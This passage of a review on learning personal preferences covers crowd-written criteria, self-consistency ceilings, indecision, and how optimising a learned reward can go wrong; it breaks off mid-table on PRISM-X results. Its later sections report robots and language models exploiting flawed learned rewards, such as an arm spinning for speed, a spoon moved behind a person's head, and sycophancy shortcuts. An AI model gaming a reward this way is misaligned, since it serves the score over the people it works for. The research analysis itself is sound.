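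The simulated researchers in the last column decide by fixed weights, so there are no conditional rules to find. The system added some anyway and accuracy fell slightly, so some worthless rules evidently passed its check. In a separate test with a smaller language model, skipping the check lowered final accuracy on held-out pairs from 61.3% to 60.2%, so the check does seem to help a little.

The best evidence that a model has learned something specific to a person comes from two researchers who judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five, giving ten conflicting choices. A model that ignores who is asking must get five of those ten choices right. Personal weights raised this to six, and personal rules to eight. However, Fan and colleagues chose these two people as an illustration, and the method's overall accuracy for one of them fell from seven out of ten to six. Still, a larger version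 of this test would be more informative than another comparison of averages.

### Criteria written by a crowd

People can also write the rules themselves. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 sensitive questions. Participants then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Around 15,000 criteria for 986 questions remained after cleaning.

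Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted relevant Islamic context. The researchers therefore made a short version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per question. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the answer should cite evidence from real trials, give thorough pros and cons, discuss incentives to work, and not imply that poorer people are lazy. An answer's score is the share of the criteria it meets. The full version keeps all the criteria and gives more weight to those with higher ratings and more raters.

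Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the scores predict preferences out of sample by having 982 people rank new sets of answers to 140 of the questions. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Participants in both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, for both the full and short versions. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each question, the scores matched the average ranking on 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for the short one.

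Four short sentences did as well as about fifteen, and strangers' criteria worked about as well for newcomers as for the original group. One would expect the gap between 60% and 75% when a single ranking is applied to people who disagree, since averaging cancels much of the disagreement.

However, the new answers were related to the criteria. For each question, people ranked the crowd's favourite original answer, a version that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be more helpful in general. This design tests whether adding what people asked for makes an answer more popular, but it shows less about how well the criteria would sort answers written without them. On the original four answers, the scores agreed with the crowd on only 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the short one, even though participants had seen those answers before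 rating the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures are hard to compare because the spread of scores differed between the two sets of answers.

The transfer is also narrower than TidyBot's or CLIPR's. Each list belongs to one question, so a list about basic income can rank new answers about basic income but not answers about rent control. The lists also describe a crowd's preferences, not one person's. A more personal test could use the returning participants' own ratings of the criteria to predict their new rankings. If those ratings predicted no better than the crowd's, that would be evidence against using stated criteria for personalisation.

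### What the written criteria miss

However well people write their criteria, some of what they like may not fit into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026) tries to measure how much. It covers 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project adopted and which stories Reddit users upvoted. For each task, it compares three predictors:

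- one that uses only properties a program can check, such as whether a code change passes its tests;
- one that adds criteria stated in words, which a language model applies to each text;
- a full model trained directly on the texts and the outcomes, with the criteria as extra input.

Accuracy here is the chance that a predictor scores a random preferred text above a random text from the rest, so guessing gets 0.5. For upvoted stories, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. These are improvements over guessing of 0.165 and 0.292, so the criteria captured 57% of the full model's improvement. The paper reports the missing share for this task as 34% to 43%.

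Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Jokes were near the top of the lower range, which surprised the researchers, and criteria such as misdirection accounted for much of what was captured. Choices by expert juries and editors were easier to capture than popular votes, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging.

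The gap between the full model and the criteria matters most when a system has to pick one winner. The full model did better on 13 of 16 such tasks. It was 17 percentage points more likely to pick, from several papers, the one that later became highly cited, and 6 points more likely to pick the most upvoted story.

The researchers tested whether having too few criteria, or the wrong ones, limited accuracy. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised accuracy on the stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that an unlimited number would reach only 0.668. Better instructions and stronger judges helped only slightly, and more flexible ways of combining the criteria didn't help at all. Algorithms found these criteria by searching for whatever predicted the outcomes, so criteria that people stated themselves would probably capture less.

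The paper doesn't claim to have shown that the missing part is impossible to put into words. Two annotators looked at texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, and they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, all of which are easy to name. But novelty is hard to judge from one text, and the full model had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of others. A language model that could compare each story with earlier ones might close some of the gap using the same words.

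Part of the gap could also come from shortcuts. Like the reward models trained on PRISM, a full model can pick up cues that nobody has thought to list. The researchers removed the ones they found, which narrowed the gap on the stories without closing it. But they relied partly on a language model to decide which cues were illegitimate.

The study also measures what groups of people share and treats an individual's peculiarities as noise. One person's taste might be easier to write down than a crowd's, since the gap was smaller with fewer judges, but it might also be harder, because there is much less data to base the wording on.

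### Reading the rule and checking it

The main argument for written rules is that a person can correct them. If CLIPR generates the rule "avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch" and the user meant only coffee, changing one line fixes the problem, whereas a reward model would need new training data. Better rules can improve results substantially, as when TidyBot's accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.5% with human-written summaries. Rules can also be reused in other systems. In the CLIPR experiments, rules generated by one language model often worked about as well in another, and sometimes better.

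This only helps if people notice when a rule is wrong, and none of these studies tested that directly. In one sample conversation from the CLIPR study, the user is on a diet but says they like sweet things. One of the resulting rules is to choose the *least* sweet option when only indulgent snacks are available. That sounds sensible for somebody on a diet but may be the opposite of what the user wants, although the paper leaves out part of the conversation, so the user may have asked for it. Someone skimming twelve rules could easily approve it. A simple test would be to slip another person's rule into each list and count how often the list's owner objects.

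Even a correct rule needs interpreting. In another example from the same study, a user who avoids caffeine after lunch asks for a drink at 3 p.m., and the choices are hot coffee, iced tea and cola, which all normally contain caffeine. The model picks the iced tea, partly on the grounds that it is "non-caffeinated style". The written rule doesn't cover this case, so the choice depends on the model's own assumptions. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models often fail to follow a user's values even when told to, so giving a model a good list of preferences doesn't guarantee that it will decide well.

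A developer can use both written rules and a full model. When the two disagree about which item is best, the full model is right more often, though on some tasks only slightly. In picking out upvoted stories, the rules were right in about 40% of the cases where only one of the two was right. Those disagreements would be good cases to show the person.

Written rules also make transfer tests much easier to design. A tester can look for another rule that fits the same examples and find a case where the two rules give different answers, whereas with an ordinary reward model the tester has to guess which shortcut it might have learned. In the wardrobe example, asking where the black socks go is enough to distinguish the two rules.

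## How to read a poor score on unseen items

If a tidying robot puts the black socks in the wrong place, it may have the wrong rule, it may have seen too few examples, or the owner may have sorted the original ones carelessly. A low score over many unseen items is ambiguous in the same way. If a model of the flat-hunter matches only 78% of their choices between new flats, there are at least four possible explanations, and they need different fixes.

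| Explanation | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers inconsistently | Ask the same questions again | The second answers often differ from the first |
| There were too few examples | Draw a learning curve, by retraining on larger and larger shares of the data | Accuracy on unseen items is still rising when the data run out |
| The model can't express the person's rule | Fit a richer model to the same data | The richer model does clearly better on unseen items |
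| The model learned a different rule | Run a transfer test | Accuracy collapses on pairs where the suspected shortcut and the person's rule disagree |

Several of these can be true at once, and each check can mislead.

### The best score any model could get

The *self-consistency ceiling* is the highest accuracy any predictor can expect, given how often the person answers the same question differently. To estimate it, a tester asks some questions twice. Suppose the flat-hunter has a settled answer to every question and gives it with probability q each time. Two answers agree if both are the settled answer or both are slips:

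agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q, and taking the settled answer to be the more common one, gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If 82% of the repeated answers agree, the square root is 0.8 and q is 0.9. The best possible model always predicts the settled answer, so it matches 90% of the recorded choices. The model at 78% is therefore 12 points below the best possible score, though it is 22 points below 100%.

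A good model can score above 82%, so treating that figure as the ceiling is the opposite mistake. The flat-hunter makes new slips when answering a second time, and a good model's predictions don't include them. For the same reason, Hoffman's weighted sum could match a judge's ratings better than the judge's own second attempt did. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) makes the same distinction for ratings, with one ceiling for a model as good as a typical rater and a stricter one for a model that knows the true average rating.

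The model also matches the flat-hunter's settled answers more often than the 78% score suggests. If the 10% slip rate is the same for every pair, the model must match about 85% of the settled answers, because 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78.

The calculation assumes that q is the same for every pair. If instead the flat-hunter always gives the same answer to 64% of the pairs and picks either option with equal probability for the other 36%, repeated answers would still agree 82% of the time, but the ceiling would also be 82%. If q can vary, 82% agreement is compatible with any ceiling from 82% to 90%, so the model is 4 to 12 points below the ceiling. Asking each question more than twice would narrow this range.

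The estimate of the ceiling also assumes that slips are independent. If the flat-hunter remembers the first answer and repeats it, agreement rises and the estimate comes out too high. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 100 repeated questions and 82% agreement, sampling error alone leaves the ceiling between about 85% and 94%.

A model score above the ceiling is suspect. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats it as a sign that the ceiling is too low, that test answers have leaked into training, or that the ceiling and the score aren't measured comparably. The paper also estimates the ceiling from one group of annotators and scores the model against another group's labels, because a ceiling built from the test labels would fit the noise in those labels.

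Sometimes inconsistent ratings explain only a small part of a poor score. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model predicted how safe people would find the places in a set of images, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.262 with their ratings. Individual ratings were very noisy, but the study averaged about seven per image, which put the highest achievable correlation at 0.737. The model reached about 35% of that, so most of the shortfall needs another explanation.

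### The same kidney question ten times

Boerstler and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency in the kidney task, using answers from 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two. Each study repeated six hand-picked pairs of patients in every session. To make the pairs harder to recognise, the researchers randomly switched the patients' sides and changed the order of the facts.

People in Study Two gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when one patient was the obvious choice, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three pairs designed to divide opinion. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer on at least one of the six pairs.

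These percentages are estimates of q, because they count how often each person chose the patient they chose more often. With independent slips, a figure of 86% means that two answers agree only about 76% of the time. Anyone who mistook the 86% for agreement would put the ceiling at 92%. (The measure also flatters very inconsistent people. Someone who tossed a coin ten times would score 62% on average.)

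The difference between 99% and 86% shows that q varies between pairs. People were less consistent when a model fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair, so haste probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. These close calls tend to get the least reliable answers, even though, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, they are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

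The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the predictions of two models of the same person matched 81% of the time in Study One and 80% in Study Two. A reader could easily conclude from the mismatches that people follow different rules on different days.

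To check this, they generated answers from a single fixed policy. In Study One, it favoured the patient with more dependents and broke ties by favouring, in order, the one who drank less, the one with fewer crimes, and the one with more life to gain. Every answer followed the policy, but models fitted to separate sessions agreed only 88% of the time (89% in Study Two), because sixty answers per session weren't enough to identify it. If the policy is a fair stand-in for a real person, more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person would have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

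The remaining gap may partly reflect occasional mistakes, though Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. The policy makes no mistakes, so a person who followed a fixed rule but occasionally made them would also produce models that agree less than 88% of the time. A fairer baseline would add mistakes to the policy at the rate measured with the repeated questions.

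The larger follow-up by Keswani and colleagues, with 404 people and up to five sessions, gives better evidence of change. They sorted people by how consistent their repeated answers were and by how similar the models from different sessions were. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people below the median on both measures than for the 147 above it on both. Inconsistent answers would explain some of that gap. But in three of four tests, errors for the less stable group also rose with the number of questions since training, and slips at a constant rate would not cause that rise.

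Even then, the choices don't show why someone changed. Some people relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have got tired, and a developer would want to follow the change only in the first case. In both this study and Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, the repeated pairs came up twice per session, so it is possible to compare how often people disagree with themselves within a session and between sessions. Similar rates would suggest slips, while a higher rate between sessions would suggest that something has changed.

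### More data, a richer model or a different test

A learning curve shows whether more examples of the same kind would help. If the flat-hunter's model scores 70% after 50 pairs, 74% after 100 and 78% after 200, more pairs would probably help. If it scores 78% after 100, 200 and 400, more of the same are unlikely to help. Accuracy on the training pairs can also help explain a poor score. A flexible model with too little data often fits those pairs almost perfectly but does badly on new ones, while a model that can't express the rule gets many of the training pairs wrong too.

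A flat curve can result from the choice of examples, even when the person is consistent. Scores on the Deep Value Benchmark, for instance, stayed flat because the examples never separated the value from the surface feature.

Suppose the flat-hunter rejects any commute over 40 minutes and otherwise takes the cheaper flat. A model with one weight for rent and one for commute time can't represent this rule, however many pairs it is trained on. If adding a commute cut-off raises accuracy on unseen flats from 78% to 88%, the first model was probably too simple.

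If the richer model does no better, the result is harder to interpret, because richer models usually need more data. In the second kidney study, one neural network did much worse than logistic regression, even though a neural network can represent the weighted sum that logistic regression uses. A tester can work around this problem by simulating choices that follow the suspected rule, with the same number of pairs and the same error rate as the real data. If the simple model also drops to about 78% on the simulated choices, its simplicity could explain the real score.

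A transfer test can be more decisive because slips and wrong rules affect the score differently. Slips pull accuracy towards 50% but not below it. If the flat-hunter gives their settled answer 90% of the time, a model that always predicts the opposite of that answer will score 10%. So a score far below 50% on a reasonably large set of pairs means the model is following some other rule on those pairs.

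A model that scores poorly on unseen items may be following the wrong rule because it can't express the right one. For example, a weighted sum that adds a fixed amount for each dependent can't match someone who gives patients the same credit for one dependent as for two. Training a richer model on the same data would help show whether the original model was too simple or the data favoured a shortcut.

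The ceiling needs to be measured again on the transfer pairs, because these are often close calls. In the dependents example, even the person's exact rule would have scored only 73% on the disputed pairs, which would have looked like a failure against a ceiling estimated from ordinary pairs.

### When there may be no settled answer

All of this assumes that the person has a settled answer. Flanigan and Si (2026) question this in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family, which can conflict with no further principle to decide between them.

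The model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. The person can decide only if the total evidence is large enough and one side's lead is a large enough share of that total. In one set of simulations, Flanigan and Si put both thresholds at 0.25. Two invented comparisons show what this means:

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | A's lead | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict, because the lead is only 6% of the total |
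| 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Indifference, because the total is below 0.25 |

Their example of a conflict is a runaway trolley that must hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers. If it must instead hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, most people are indifferent. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the lead, so with the amount of noise in these simulations, it predicts a 62% chance of choosing A in both rows. When the person has to pick one option, the choice is recorded like any other preference.

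Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolve indecision in different ways, but trained the learner on the assumption that they followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Each loss below is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst available options.

| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that clearly favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
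| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Any of these learned models would score well on a test of random cases. On unusual cases, a model could score poorly because of how the person coped with questions they couldn't answer.

One remedy is to let people say that they can't decide. With wider bands of indecision, a simulated learner that used these answers had an error of 0.014 in its estimated weights after 100 questions, out of a maximum of 2. A learner given forced choices from people who actually followed the formula had an error of 0.16. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34 and may never lead to the correct weights, so a learning curve can level off because of how a developer handled those answers.

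Forced choices about single cases can also hide a priority completely. Suppose someone has two food parcels to give to a relative and a stranger. They mainly want each to get one, but slightly favour the relative. If a researcher asks only about the first parcel, the person would want to give it to whoever won't get the second, but they don't know who that is. In Flanigan and Si's model, the two possibilities cancel out, leaving only the slight preference for the relative. The same happens with the second parcel, so the learned model gives the relative both, which is close to the worst outcome by the person's own standards.

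The learned model would still predict every answer about single parcels as well as any model could, so a tester could find the problem only by asking about both parcels together. The result depends on the person giving equal weight to both possibilities. Someone who assumed that the relative would get the second parcel anyway might well give the first to the stranger. With other priorities, no set of scores for single cases fits the answers, however many answers there are, and the person merely looks inconsistent.

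Some evidence suggests that real people are conflicted in this way. Flanigan and Si reanalysed the 20 interviews about kidney patients and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. One person said they "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". But the signs included hedging and going back and forth, which are common when people think aloud. Only eight people showed such signs on at least two of their three pairs.

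### Inferring a value nobody has shown

De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic that there is a structure to find. He calls the difficulty of predicting values that someone has never shown the *value generalization problem*. He proposes modeling people's reasons because, he claims, people value many things for their effects on other things. This lets him predict with confidence that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom.

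His formula makes the value of an outcome equal to its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

value of an outcome = its own value + sum of its expected effects on other valued outcomes

In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding the flu is worth 100 points to her, she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, and the injection itself is worth −2 points to her. Getting vaccinated is then worth 6 − 2 = 4 points. If she learns she is already immune, it is worth −2 points.

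Miriam's beliefs have changed, but her basic values haven't. A model that had learned only that she likes being vaccinated would now make a wrong prediction, and her values would seem to have changed. More records of past vaccinations wouldn't fix the model, but asking Miriam why she gets vaccinated probably would.

This doesn't fully answer Flanigan and Si, who object that people sometimes can't add everything up in a single currency, as the formula does. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research that explains motivation in terms of such a currency, but he offers no experiment showing that a system can predict people's values this way. His scorpion is an easy case, because health, comfort and sleep all count against it. Both views could be right about different items, since reasons may predict a person's values well when that person's priorities agree and less well when they conflict.

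He also leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. A tester has to settle this before scoring, because a model that predicts what the smoker would want if better informed will do badly on a test of what the smoker actually chooses.

### A different sense of what is similar

A model can also learn a correct lesson and apply it to the wrong items. Someone who objects to stealing sweets will probably object to other kinds of theft, but a model that groups actions by their wording might predict that they object to buying sweets. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether models generalise better when they represent similarity more as people do.

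One study used 50 short descriptions of actions, which people had rated for morality and for similarity to one another. Each learner had a fixed table of similarities from one of about 20 language models. It learned from the ratings of 25 actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

Learners with more human-like similarity tables tended to choose more moral actions from the unseen set. The correlation was 0.63 when all similarities were included, and 0.77 with only those between seen and unseen actions, which determine how learning transfers. Gradually adjusting the tables to match people's similarity judgements also improved the results, which suggests that the similarities themselves affected the learners' choices.

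The pattern held for nine of the ten qualities tested, including fairness and honesty. The exception was the difficulty of an action, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on the individual. This matters for learning one person's rule, because the study averaged ratings over 20 people and so tested only what they share. A personal version would use the flat-hunter's own judgements of which flats are alike. If using those judgements raised the score with the same training pairs, the model's original measure of similarity was at least part of the problem.

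### What a low score justifies

Whatever the cause, a model that often mispredicts the flat-hunter's choices in a new city shouldn't sign leases there. But the low score doesn't show that the model never learned the commute rule, or that it will fail on next week's listings in the old city. If the flat-hunter's repeated answers in the new city agree only 55% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy could be as low as 55% and is at most about 66%. A model that scores 64% may then already capture nearly everything predictable about their preferences, and it would be more useful to ask why these choices are hard than to collect another thousand pairs. If the repeated answers agree 98% of the time, the ceiling is about 99%, and the same 64% means that something is wrong with the data or the model.

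## What happens when the learned model guides a system

A model that predicts preferences well on unseen items can still be unsafe to act on. In a test, somebody else picks the options and the model only ranks them. But an assistant that uses the model to choose a flat and sign the lease searches the whole market for the highest score. A flat can score highly because it is good or because the model badly overrates it, and the longer the assistant searches, the more likely it is to find one that the model overrates.

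### One bad flat in a thousand

Suppose 1% of flats are excellent and worth 0.9 to the flat-hunter, on a scale from 0 to 1. One flat in 1,000 is very cheap but two hours from the office, and worth 0. The rest are worth about 0.5. A learned model scores every flat correctly except the remote ones, which it scores 1. Only about one random pair in 500 contains a remote flat, so the model would be over 99% accurate on an ordinary held-out test.

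The assistant looks at some number of random flats and takes the one with the highest score. Its *regret* is the average value it loses, by the flat-hunter's standards, compared with the best policy. Here the best policy is always to take an excellent flat.

| Flats searched | Chance of taking a remote flat | Average value to the flat-hunter | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
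| 10 | 1% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Searching more flats helps the assistant up to about 160, but searching beyond that does harm. A developer who watched only the model's scores would see them keep rising towards 1. The harm can occur without a new city or a change in the market, because all the flats come from the same source as the test items.

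Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version of this for language models. In the method they study, *best-of-N*, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. They measure the reward model's error as the average squared gap between its scores and the true values, over the answers the language model normally writes. For any way of choosing an answer, there is a case with that average error in which

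regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × average squared error)

C measures how rare the good answers are. If the best policy draws from a set that makes up one in 100 of the usual answers, C is 100. The result applies when C is at least 16. The remote flats give an average squared error of 0.001 × 1² = 0.001, so the formula gives a regret of at least 0.08 if good answers are one in 100, and at least 0.25 if they are one in 1,000.

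A learned model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about a rare option. When a rare option gets a high score, the score alone isn't enough to determine whether the option is excellent or worthless. A system guided by the model risks disaster if it chooses that option, and may miss the best one available if it doesn't.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that most reward models with low average error lead to high regret. Huang and colleagues also designed a more cautious method whose guarantee essentially matches the limit. So low average error guarantees low regret when good options are common enough in the data and the system chooses cautiously. In one of their experiments, on maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The cautious method's accuracy didn't fall.

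### Robots that passed the preference test

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) reported the founding experiments on this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low test error but leads to bad behaviour when a system optimises it.

In their main tasks, simulated robot arms must reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on someone's arm. Each task has a known formula for the true reward. The researchers trained an expert robot on that formula, then produced better and worse runs by replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. They also used the formula to label which of two runs was preferred. They trained a neural network on 52,326 of these preference pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from separate runs. They then trained new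 robots to maximise the network's scores.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success rate, robot trained on the learned reward | Success rate, robot trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A robot can also fail because its training didn't find the behaviour with the highest score. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by scoring both robots with the learned reward. On the feeding task, the worse robot got 277 points and the better one 124, so the training had found high-scoring behaviour and the reward was wrong.

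The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun. In the training runs, faster joint movement coincided with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the new robot could spin so much faster than anything in the training data that its speed outweighed the distance to the target.

In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, so in effect it increased as the spoon moved further back. In almost every training run, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where moving back also means moving closer. The new robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

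Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what made the problem worse:

- **Distractor features.** The network's inputs included facts that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles. Removing them greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused the position of the spoon, which does matter. Deleting irrelevant features therefore can't fix every wrong rule.
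- **Noise.** One simulated user followed the Bradley–Terry formula and mislabelled just under 3% of pairs in one set of runs. Test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfectly consistent user, but the resulting robots did far worse.
- **Partial observation.** When the network had no information about where the food was, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With that information it succeeded 97% of the time. (This comparison started from a better reward than the one in the table.) A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food, so the missing facts were necessary for learning what the user wanted but not for doing the task.

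This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward, because that result assumes unlimited data. With a finite dataset and an ordinary neural network, the extra information about strength of preference evidently didn't make up for the wrong labels.

The noise experiment also shows that a reward that looks more accurate on the training runs can be less accurate in the situations that robots reach when optimising. Tien and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between two reward functions, where 0 means they are equivalent. The reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward than the one learned from consistent choices on the training runs (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it in the situations that robots reached when optimising (0.164 against 0.130). These differences are small, and the figures are averages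 over three training runs.

In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run forwards, however, the rewards learned from the two larger datasets were roughly right. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. The researchers attributed the remaining poor performance to the robot's training. Misidentification therefore seems less likely when the true rule is simple and the model has the relevant feature directly. The scratching task also suggests this, because performance improved greatly once the inputs included a single feature recording whether the robot had scratched properly, although the network could in principle have worked that out from the other inputs.

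### Attempts at a remedy

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies in the same study, and neither worked. They first penalised the robot for entering situations that a classifier flagged as unlike the training data. The robot learned to exploit the classifier too, and did even worse. They also collected new preferences about the robot's latest behaviour and retrained the reward, repeating this 50 times. Test error stayed very low but the behaviour stayed poor, though they call this second experiment preliminary.

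Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had somewhat more success by changing which comparisons the person makes. In one task, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water coincides with success. A learner may therefore reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

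Their method looks for the run whose place in the person's ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. The person compares this run with a few others until its place is clear, and the method then works out how it compares with every other run in the ranking. On a version of the task with lava in the way, this raised the average true reward from 8.7 to 17.7. The new method learned the right goal much more reliably than the standard method, which sometimes learned the wrong one.

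Average reward rose on all six tasks, but only negligibly on one where every method did badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that five training runs per task give fairly weak statistical evidence. They also kept the simulated person's error rate low, which matters because a single wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place and produce several wrong comparisons. The method needs some runs in which the agent stops away from the goal, because otherwise both rules fit.

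For language models, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise a reward model when its scores correlate with known shortcuts, such as length and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They report that the reward model is more accurate on unfamiliar preference data and that language models trained with it rely less on shortcuts. But a developer has to list the shortcuts beforehand, which is easier for length than for the spinning of a robot arm. And if someone likes long answers, a penalty on length removes part of the rule the reward model is meant to learn.

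### Accurate personal models and the answers they produce

A reward model can learn the wrong rule and still predict test preferences well, so test accuracy is a doubtful guide for choosing one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that language models optimised against reward models of similar accuracy can have quite different regret. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the same is true of personalised reward models.

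They mostly studied *reward-guided decoding*, in which the reward model steers an answer while the language model is writing it. At each step, the system takes the most likely next words, adds a bonus to each based on the reward model's score, and picks the word with the highest total. This avoids training a separate language model for every user. But it requires the reward model to score unfinished answers sensibly, and the usual accuracy test uses only complete ones.

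The researchers first checked whether the combined score still favoured the answer that the person preferred. They used Kendall's correlation to compare how methods ranked on this check with how they ranked on reward-model accuracy. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.08 to 0.31 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.17 to 0.29 for PRISM. Of two methods picked at random, the more accurate one also does better on the check about 65% of the time if the correlation is 0.31, and about 54% of the time if it is 0.08. These figures are imprecise because they come from only about eight methods per dataset.

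The next test used text that people had actually written. The system had to write a title for a researcher's abstract, and Rezk and colleagues measured how many words it shared with the researcher's own title. The preference pairs consisted of that title and one that another researcher had written for a similar abstract. These are some of the results with the largest language model, which had 7 billion parameters:

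| Guidance | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Word overlap with the real title (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that is the same for everyone | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE (personalised) | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF (personalised) | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL (personalised) | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| None | – | 45.5 |
| None, but with retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Across all the methods and four sizes of language model, the correlation between ranking accuracy and word overlap was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15. Rezk and colleagues call this a "complete decoupling" of ranking answers from producing good ones.

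That goes further than the results allow. Guidance from the first three reward models in the table barely changed the titles, which overlapped with the real ones almost as much without it. If steering has so little effect, a more accurate reward model can't help much. The accuracy test may also have measured the wrong thing, because the rejected title belonged to a different paper and a model could often pick the right title from how well it fitted the abstract. This would explain why a model given no information about the author reached 85%. Finally, a researcher might like a title that shares few words with the one they wrote.

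The practical warning still holds, because a developer who picked the most accurate reward model wouldn't have got the best titles. Judging the titles by the reward model's own scores would have been worse. The reward model shared by all users scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although they overlapped with the real titles by only half a point more.

The problem may be the steering more than the reward models. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a personalised ranking model that chooses between complete answers. On all nine datasets, it chose better answers from sets of 64 than four general reward models did, judged by overlap with a reference text. The general models mostly did worse as the number of answers grew. When the system steered a single answer instead, it gained much less. On seven of the nine datasets, the result fell between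 taking the first answer and letting the ranking model choose from four. A personalised model can therefore be useful for choosing between finished answers even if it is poor at guiding the choice of the next word.

### The PRISM participants come back

Word overlap is a poor substitute for asking the person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 participants from the original PRISM study, two years after they had rated answers for it. Each person talked to four language models side by side without knowing which was which:

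- the *base model*, an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
- the *pooled model*, which the researchers had tuned on all the PRISM participants' preferences together;
- the *individual model*, tuned on the same data but with ten extra inputs that stood for the person asking, learned from that person's ratings;
- the *prompted model*, which received a written description of the person. Some participants' descriptions contained only demographic details, and others also summarised their past preferences.

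The two tuned models learned from the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Participants had one conversation with each model on each of four subjects. Three subjects came from the original study, and the fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new. Participants chose the best opening answer, continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated them. They also said how much they would pay for each model.

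| | Individual | Pooled | Base | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answer chosen as best | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
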